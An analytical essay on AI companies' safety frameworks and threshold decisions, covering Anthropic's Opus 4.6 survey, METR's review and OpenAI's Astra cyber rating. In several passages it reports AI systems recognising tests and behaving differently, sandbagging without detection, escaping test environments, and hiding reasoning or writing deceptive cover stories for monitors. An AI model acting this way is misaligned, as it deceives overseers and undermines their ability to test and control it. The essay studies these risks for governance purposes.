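Anthropic gives two main reasons. First, it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, and it found fixed lists "overly rigid". Second, it argues that one company can't make the industry safe, and that the world might end up more dangerous if Anthropic stopped while careless developers carried on. So it now promises to delay a very capable model only if it is clearly in the lead, in which case it will wait until it can make the strong argument. If every serious competitor has strong safety measures, it promises to match them. In other situations, it says it would consider a pause.

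The difficulty of specifying tests is a reason for vaguer thresholds, but the problem of competitors is only a reason not to promise to stop. A company could still define precisely the point at which everyone should stop, and say so if it releases a model past that point because others won't stop. Anthropic goes some way towards this by promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies.

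The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of breaking promises that people had relied on in making important decisions. He argues that, for outsiders, the point of the old levels was to constrain Anthropic, and that a company can always convince itself that its own argument is strong: "They decide what is a good argument." The charge has some force because Anthropic repeated its commitment in 2024 not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, though it had always called the policy a living document and could have changed any version. The commitment was never wholly unconditional. The policy before version 3 already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent ones, an exception that version 3 made close to the general rule.

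Replacing a cut-off with an argument also changes how disputes end. A cut-off can settle a dispute by itself if people accept it, but somebody has to judge whether an argument is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgment. People can learn more from an argument, though, because critics can attack its steps. Anthropic says it will work towards regular outside review of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For now, outside review is compulsory only when a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release.

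Anthropic has kept revising its thresholds since February. In version 3.0, the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, but the model had to be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would need. The revisions therefore tightened the rules by covering less severe harm, but seem to have loosened them by requiring a more capable model.

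### What an assessment of twelve frameworks found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

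No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm partly in numbers, and xAI's framework at the time specified more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but neither company gave an acceptable probability for such harm. No company described how it had decided what risk to tolerate. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numeric risk thresholds.

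Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it. They also argue that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. This is a good reason to publish a number even if nobody can measure the risk accurately. If a company raises its tolerance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, anyone can see that it now accepts more risk, whereas a change from "low" to "acceptable" is ambiguous.

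The grades themselves depend on judgement. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They explain that they graded written commitments, whereas AI Lab Watch looked at a wider range of evidence. A company could therefore do well on Stelling and colleagues' scale by promising a lot, even if it kept few of its promises. The assessment also discloses that SaferAI, the organization behind it, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

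### What laws and codes require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. As quoted by xAI, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition sets no numeric threshold for the probability of such harm.

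The fine is up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law doesn't commit companies to any shared minimum. The fine also gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, so it will tend to make their promises vaguer. If xAI still promised that its models would answer fewer than 5% of forbidden questions, a result of 6% would show that it had broken its promise, whereas it would be very hard to show that a company had failed to use "overall judgment". Nobody outside xAI knows whether it dropped its cut-offs for this reason, and there were good reasons to drop them anyway. Zvi raised a similar suspicion about Anthropic's reluctance to call its goals commitments.

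Porter's theory implies that rules should become stricter as outside pressure grows, as they did for American accountants and the Army Corps of Engineers. But California let the companies write the rules themselves. Distrust may produce strict numbers only if the distrustful people have some control over them.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. To judge by the frameworks that OpenAI and xAI wrote with the code in mind, companies have to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also have to estimate probability and severity and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable with some margin of safety, though they still choose what counts as acceptable.

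Outside audits could help hold companies to their frameworks, but their value depends on what the auditors check. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The auditor could therefore confirm that the right people had signed a risk assessment without checking whether it was correct.

### A proposal for common thresholds

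Anterola and colleagues want all companies to accept the same minimum thresholds and measure them in the same way, while remaining free to set stricter ones. The companies' current rules are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks depended on how much extra harm a model would cause, OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, and Anthropic dropped the category in version 3 of its framework. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's.

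One proposal for cyberattacks starts with a test in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at least some of the time. No model released before 2026 had managed this. Among models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The rule would fix how much computation a model may use in the test, because models keep getting further when given more.

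A threshold of "more than zero" is attractive because nobody has to defend a figure such as 5%. Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt isn't enough to cross the threshold. But this gives no protection, because the lower end is above zero whenever a model has succeeded at least once. With one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.3%.

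The number of attempts matters more. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so it would stay below the threshold about a third of the time. With 50 attempts, it would almost always reach it. Anterola and colleagues say that everyone should fix the number of attempts in advance, but that number should probably also be much larger than ten.

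The proposal concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number, and this restraint makes the rest of it more credible. It also acknowledges that no existing body could enforce a shared threshold. Companies could still agree to publish results on the same test, and outsiders would at least learn which models had passed the same point.

### When measurement changes behaviour

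A widely used score can change the thing it measures, which sociologists call reactivity. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) describes this effect in American law schools, which a news magazine ranks every year. The ranking formula included new students' admission test scores and graduates' employment, so a school could rise without teaching anyone better. Schools put more scholarship money into attracting applicants with high scores. Some moved applicants with lower scores into part-time courses, which the formula left out, or gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs.

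If an AI company makes a release depend on a particular honesty test, its engineers may train the model on questions much like those in the test. The score will improve, but the model may not become more honest elsewhere. Public grades for safety frameworks could have the same effect, since it is much easier to add a paragraph about risk tolerance than to work out what risk to tolerate.

People can also react by moving the threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to be reached before a model's abilities become dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company investigates, and if it decides that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable, it may update the threshold. This is often reasonable, since a threshold that causes false alarms should be changed. But if the company moves the threshold each time a more capable model reaches it, reaching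 the threshold may never lead to any other action.

Google DeepMind also allows itself to adjust the thresholds if progress is so fast that the safety margin has become too small. If nearly all its changes made the thresholds harder to reach, and came just after a model had reached one, that would suggest that the company was making them because it wanted to release models. Outsiders could check for this pattern if the company published the old threshold, the new one and the result that prompted each change.

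The last kind of reactivity, in which a model detects that it is being tested, has no equivalent in law school rankings. A model may recognize an artificial situation, such as an email account containing only a few suspiciously convenient messages, and behave differently as a result. xAI warned of this in 2025 and added that the change could be unintentional. A model could have learned to behave better in such situations without planning to deceive anyone.

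A reassuring result can be almost worthless if models recognize that they are being tested. Suppose a test would expose half of all dangerous models if none of them recognized it. If dangerous models recognize it nine times in ten and then behave well, it will expose only 5% of them. Nearly every model, dangerous or not, would pass, and repeating the test would help much less than testers might expect, because a model that recognized it once will probably recognize it again.

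Tests of what a model can do are somewhat more reliable than tests of how it tends to behave. A model that breaks into a system has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. But a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because the model might have failed on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without the monitors detecting it.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe models that are increasingly able to evade detection. At the first tier, a model can understand that it is being tested when prompted to, and may underperform when told to. At the second, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. At the third, it is stealthy enough that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". As a model approaches the top tier, its test results become weaker evidence that it hasn't reached it. If OpenAI suspected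 that a model was close, the safest course would be to treat it as having reached the tier, as the company says it has done with other thresholds that it couldn't rule out.

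## Two threshold decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's top tier for cyberattacks, so it tightened security as if the model had. Six months earlier, Anthropic had been similarly unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior member of its research staff. It decided the model couldn't, based mainly on a survey of sixteen employees.

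### How Anthropic ran out of tests

AI companies worry about models that can do AI research because progress might then become too fast for anyone to test each new model properly. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic calls this a very high bar in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests. A model could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks without meeting the threshold.

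The company had fixed cut-off scores in advance for a set of research tasks. A low score would have been strong evidence that the model was below the threshold, since a model that can't do an afternoon of an expert's work can't do the whole job. But a high score on these tasks doesn't show whether the model can do the whole job.

Opus 4.6 scored high on nearly all of Anthropic's automated tests. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times as fast with an experimental scaffold and 190 times as fast with the usual one. Anthropic described most of the tests as saturated, meaning the model's scores were too high to be informative, and expected to stop using them.

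The cut-offs were also inconsistent with one another. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 programming problems meant to detect a lower level of ability, just under the cut-off of 22.5. Judged by these cut-offs, the model passed most of the tests for the higher threshold but failed one for the lower, which suggests that at least some of the cut-offs were set at the wrong level.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the testing software and analyse results. A model with hidden aims could in principle have tampered with its own assessment. Anthropic found no sign of such aims and thought the risk was small.

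### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic asked sixteen technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their area, given three months of work on scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that fitted poorly with a yes, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16.

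Following up only the alarming answers corrects mistakes in just one direction, though it's reasonable to ask people about answers that don't make sense. Suppose that four of the sixteen really think replacement is likely, and that a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people then say "likely", three of them by mistake. Asking those six brings the count down to three, but it misses the fourth person who thinks replacement is likely, who is among the ten who said "unlikely".

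The survey had no cut-off fixed in advance. Anthropic wrote that it would "broadly expect" many yes answers, across most or all areas of its research, if a model had reached the threshold. For the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had used something closer to a majority rule. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected at the time that this rule was far too lenient. Greenblatt argued that if a quarter of the staff thought a model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. For Opus 4.6, 31% of the first answers were yes.

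A vote is a poor way to combine these opinions because the employees do different work. If a model could replace junior researchers in a quarter of the company's research areas, the people in those areas might all say yes and still be outvoted. But Anthropic had a reason not to rely too much on its most enthusiastic users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. It deliberately included staff in general research and maintenance roles, though it acknowledged that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

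The employees' comments are better evidence than the count. The employees reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities, to weigh the company's priorities and to change its plans when it learned something new. These failings are specific enough that a colleague who disagreed could check them by giving the model a week-long task.

Anthropic acknowledged that its finding was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing safeguards, but thought that the system for deciding this had broken down and that every other company's system was worse.

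### METR's review

Anthropic used the survey again in its first Risk Report, also from February 2026, to argue that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the argument's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

| METR's objection | How serious |
|---|---|
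| The lowest available answer covered every probability from 0% to just under 50% | Significant |
| Employees may be poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| The Risk Report counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant |
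| Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor |
| Only sixteen people answered | Minor |
| The Risk Report omitted that the improvements to scaffolding had to be "modest" | Minor |

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* uses "significant" for an objection that creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. METR would probably have called some of these objections critical if it had known only what was in the report.

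The range of answer choices seems to be the most damaging flaw. If all sixteen employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, they would all have chosen "unlikely". Anthropic could then have truthfully reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance would still be cause for concern. This also explains why METR treated the small sample as a minor problem, since a survey of 1,600 people with the same choices would have left the same doubt.

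METR's objection about acceleration concerns the threshold more than the survey. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose which questions to study, research would not be fully automated. But it could move many times faster than before, and the dangers of such fast progress would be much the same as under full automation.

The miscounted answer came from one of the five people Anthropic had contacted, and this person never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different", and the Risk Report stated that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly.

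One answer out of sixteen barely affects the estimate of what Opus 4.6 can do, but "none" suggests that the staff were unanimous. Readers of the public report could not have noticed the mistake, and METR learned of it only from its correspondence with Anthropic. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it also wrote an updated review without this objection, but it recommended that people read the original review.

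The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, and it put the crucial question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR saw no reason to think the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, though Anthropic had given it only summaries of them.

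METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of other evidence. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research unaided, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. The public use is good evidence about the model, but it came after the release, so it supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than its decision in February.

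Most of the fixes METR proposed would take little effort. Anthropic could add an answer option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or let people write any percentage. It could ask more people, word the questions neutrally and state how long each person had used the model. METR also wanted Anthropic to report measures that don't depend on opinions, such as how efficient its algorithms are becoming and how much it spends on different parts of its research.

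Under a confidentiality agreement with METR, Anthropic could block publication of the review or remove sensitive details from it while the two organizations were trying out the process. To its credit, Anthropic did neither, even though the review was critical. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can suppress the result has a reason to be gentle, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

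### From one junior researcher to the pace of progress

Anthropic has since replaced the threshold. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, a model meets the new threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress is twice as fast as before and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

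The second condition covers the case METR described, in which people still direct the research. It is harder to measure than it sounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so their combined effect grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Anyone who took "double" to mean 18-fold would set the threshold much too low, because 18-fold growth in a year is only about 32% faster than ninefold growth (ln 18 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 1.32).

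Anthropic compares the pace with two baselines, what it would have expected and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research. In July it decided that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because whatever was holding progress back might keep cancelling out the help from AI. That reasoning could turn out to be wrong if, for example, the obstacle was a chip shortage that later ended. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

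The cause of an acceleration can also be disputed. When Claude Mythos Preview came out in April, Anthropic found that it had improved faster than the earlier trend, but attributed the gain to factors other than AI speeding up the research. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold mainly because, in heavy daily use, it didn't seem close to replacing staff, especially senior staff.

Anthropic reached similar conclusions about its later models:

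- In August, it kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that it did so with less conviction, because its best task-based tests were saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.
- In September, Anthropic again rated the risk as low for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it judged to be "well below" its human researchers and engineers.
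- In November, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain.

The estimate that Benzinga reports compares research with AI to research without it, whereas the threshold compares today's pace of research with the past. If AI doubled the pace while other factors halved it, the pace wouldn't change and the model would stay below the threshold.

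METR's view of Mythos 5.2 has some weight as an independent opinion, but METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, and Anthropic had a chance to edit the text. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and approved the final wording. It refers readers to a later assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for which METR had much more internal information.

People can still disagree about whether a model that can do hard tasks can also do a whole job. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's judgement of the model's autonomy under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

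### Astra's rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at the Critical tier for cyberattacks. It reached this view the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

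The doubt had immediate consequences because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company never releases it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

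OpenAI was under pressure for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI's incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports at least three escapes by OpenAI's agents in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered for testing.

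It is hard to tell how much the rating itself slowed OpenAI down. On 18 August the company disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. It cited both the break-in and Astra's possible rating. Two weeks later it described the pause as a response to the break-in. The rule that staff must monitor all of Astra's tool use is easier to link to the rating, since OpenAI introduced it when it reached its finding on 7 August.

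Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had done much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a new set of recently disclosed security flaws. In tests led by experts, it had also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and shown that an attacker could use them.

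These results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but they don't quite match the wording of the threshold, which requires success against "many" critical systems. OpenAI still had to judge that a model able to do this to a few well-protected systems could do it to many. That inference seems sensible, and the company spent time and money as a result.

OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. When it confirmed the rating, it declined to give a date for Astra's general release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released the model two days later, only 27 days after the first announcement. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access later to people who defend computer systems.

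The decision to release Astra depended on whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the evidence on that question was more mixed. OpenAI tested whether models given very difficult tasks would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. If Astra recognized the test, its written reasoning might not have shown it, which makes the score of zero less reassuring.

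Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A Critical rating with restricted access can help with both, since it suggests that the product is powerful and the company is careful. This doesn't make the rating wrong, but it means the rating had benefits as well as drawbacks for OpenAI.

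### What the two findings did

Four questions help show whether a score measures something or is mainly used to end an argument. Did the organization set the cut-off before it saw the score? Would a different score have changed the decision? Does anyone check the score against events? Do welcome results get as much scrutiny as unwelcome ones?

Anthropic had fixed cut-offs for its research tasks, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company then turned to a survey that had no cut-off. It had a good reason, because tasks that take a few hours can't show whether a model could do a whole job. But a sceptic could fairly ask whether Anthropic would have looked for other evidence if the model had scored low. OpenAI kept to a definition of Critical that it had written more than a year earlier, although the definition was in words and left room for judgement.

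A different survey result would probably have changed little at Anthropic. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the policy then in force would have required strong security, which the model already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic had already decided to publish a Sabotage Risk Report on those risks, partly to avoid depending on such a subjective finding. The survey therefore affected what Anthropic could say about the model more than how it handled the model. Astra's rating had a larger effect because it led to new monitoring and limits on access.

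The survey question had a deadline, which is unusual for a forecast about AI risk. Three months after the survey, Anthropic could have checked whether any team had replaced a junior researcher with Opus 4.6, and followed up with the respondents who had predicted this. The absence of public reports suggests that those respondents were wrong, but nobody outside the company can see what its teams achieved.

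OpenAI's finding about Astra's abilities is easier to check, because other people can confirm whether a software flaw exists. The company said Astra had discovered two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. It will take longer to find out whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI (2026) did update some of its alignment tests after the release, and in September it added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card.

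Anthropic questioned the five employees whose answers were alarming but not the eleven whose answers were reassuring. OpenAI at least published its reassuring test results alongside its findings about Astra's ability to evade monitoring, so readers could discount the test results themselves.

Anthropic had the harder thing to prove, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. A single successful break-in is enough to show that a model can break in, but repeated failures at research don't prove that a model can't do it. OpenAI's evidence nearly established what Astra could do, and its leaders then used their judgement to decide whether to release it. Anthropic used the survey to decide a question that the tests had left open, and METR and others later looked for the answer.

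### Employees who remain unconvinced

Staff at both companies still disagree about model safety despite the ratings. In the Axios story *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

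The sources said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared that the executives would put profits first.

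The story doesn't show how common these views are. Its sources are anonymous, "many" could mean almost any share of the staff, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But two dozen people is a large number for this kind of story, and some of them have seen test results that the public hasn't.

Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them, which would undermine the ratings. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully". If that is right, a reassuring test result will be weaker evidence with each new model, and surveying employees won't help much, because the models could mislead them too.

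OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In August, for example, it had described a "Model 2" that its staff were using heavily for coding and other work but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

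Some of the dissenting employees want to know whether their companies should train stronger models at all. The two thresholds were not written for that decision. When a model crosses either threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards, and it can continue training once its leaders are satisfied with them.

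## False precision and the cost of vague words

Leaders who are satisfied with their safeguards still have to tell other people how much risk remains. Anthropic uses phrases such as "very low", while some outside researchers have begun to publish probabilities and dollar figures. Readers can interpret the same phrase as different levels of risk, but a figure can imply knowledge that nobody has.

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. If a steward glances at a crowd and reports 2,314 people, the report is falsely precise even if a later count finds exactly 2,314, because nobody can tell 2,314 people from 1,800 at a glance. False precision differs from error, which is the gap between the report and the true number, and from bias, which is a tendency to miss in the same direction, such as always guessing too high. A steward who says "about 2,000, but I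 could easily be out by a thousand" has given an honest point estimate, or single best guess, along with a warning about how far to trust it.

### Five steps to a harm

A long calculation can be falsely precise even if every figure in it is a reasonable guess. Suppose a biological weapons attack takes five steps. The attacker has to get past a model's safeguards (a probability of 0.3), get usable instructions (0.2), obtain the materials (0.1), make the weapon work (0.25) and use it before anyone intervenes (0.2). The figures are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. Multiplying them gives 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

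Now suppose the analysts are 90% sure that each figure is within a factor of three of the truth. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the 90% range for the product will extend by a factor of about 12 in either direction (3 to the power of √5, for lognormal errors), from about 1 in 39,000 to 1 in 290.

If all five estimates are wrong in the same direction by a factor of three, the product is wrong by a factor of 243 (3⁵), so the true probability could be as high as 7% or as low as 1 in 810,000. This could easily happen, because one mistaken belief can affect every step. Analysts who underestimate how capable the model is will probably underestimate how much it helps with the instructions, the materials and the weapon. Defining each probability as conditional on the earlier steps makes the multiplication correct, but it doesn't stop the analysts' errors from being correlated.

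The uncertainty also affects which single figure is best to use. Even if the errors are independent, the mean of the possible values is nearly three times the median, because the high values are much further from the median than the low ones. A calculation of expected deaths should therefore use the mean, which is between 8 and 9 in 10,000. Using the median of 3 in 10,000 would understate the danger.

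*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption it calls "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Adding detail makes the problem worse, because five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related and ten form 45. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justified very detailed models, and thought the detail could make results seem more accurate than they were.

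### Dollar figures for cyberattacks

SaferAI, the organization behind the grading of twelve companies' safety frameworks, has tried to do such calculations properly for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. The modellers choose a kind of attacker, a target and a type of attack, such as a criminal gang that locks small businesses out of their files and demands a ransom. They then estimate four figures:

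Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four figures by 30%, the total would nearly triple, to about $57 million. An analyst who overestimated each figure by 30% would overestimate the total by the same factor.

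The modellers first estimate the damage without AI, using past attacks where they can. They break down the chance of success by attack step, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Experts then estimate how each figure would change if the attackers had a model that could solve a particular task in a hacking test. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. After discussing their answers, they estimate again.

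A computer then picks random values from these ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a range for the total. Each round uses values from only one expert. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, which partly accounts for correlated errors, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so the experts estimated only the one about ransomware and small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds.

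According to the results, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. But in the one scenario assessed by both humans and an AI, their estimates of the increase differed, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The AI's probabilities were similar to the humans', but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were much lower. Its estimates for the eight scenarios that only it assessed may therefore understate the danger.

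In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The reason in the AI estimator's output was that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, and that this alone can lower the average.

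Suppose the best guess for the damage from an attack is $5 million, with limits of $1 million and $100 million. The modellers' formula for the average, (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6, gives about $20 million. If the estimator keeps the same best guess but narrows the limits to $3 million and $8 million, the average falls to about $5 million. This false precision cuts the expected damage by three quarters and makes the danger look smaller than it is, though nobody has given a reason to think that attacks do less harm.

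Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think comparisons between scenarios can help people decide what to defend first. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models on different assumptions. If the models give different totals for the damage but the same safeguard prevents the most damage in each, a company can choose that safeguard with more confidence. A low total is weaker support for releasing an AI model, because it leaves out any dangers that the scenarios don't cover.

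Murray and colleagues point out that people can check a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage against later losses, while a prediction of a "significant" increase is very hard to refute. Such a check works only for large changes. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion, the amount in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, would be 0.2% of the central figure, too little to notice in the total.

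### Forecasts of an epidemic

There is no yearly loss data for engineered epidemics, so researchers have asked for forecasts instead. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

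In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Comparing 1.25% with 0.4% is useful even if both figures are wrong, because it shows how much the experts expect these safeguards to reduce the risk.

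Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

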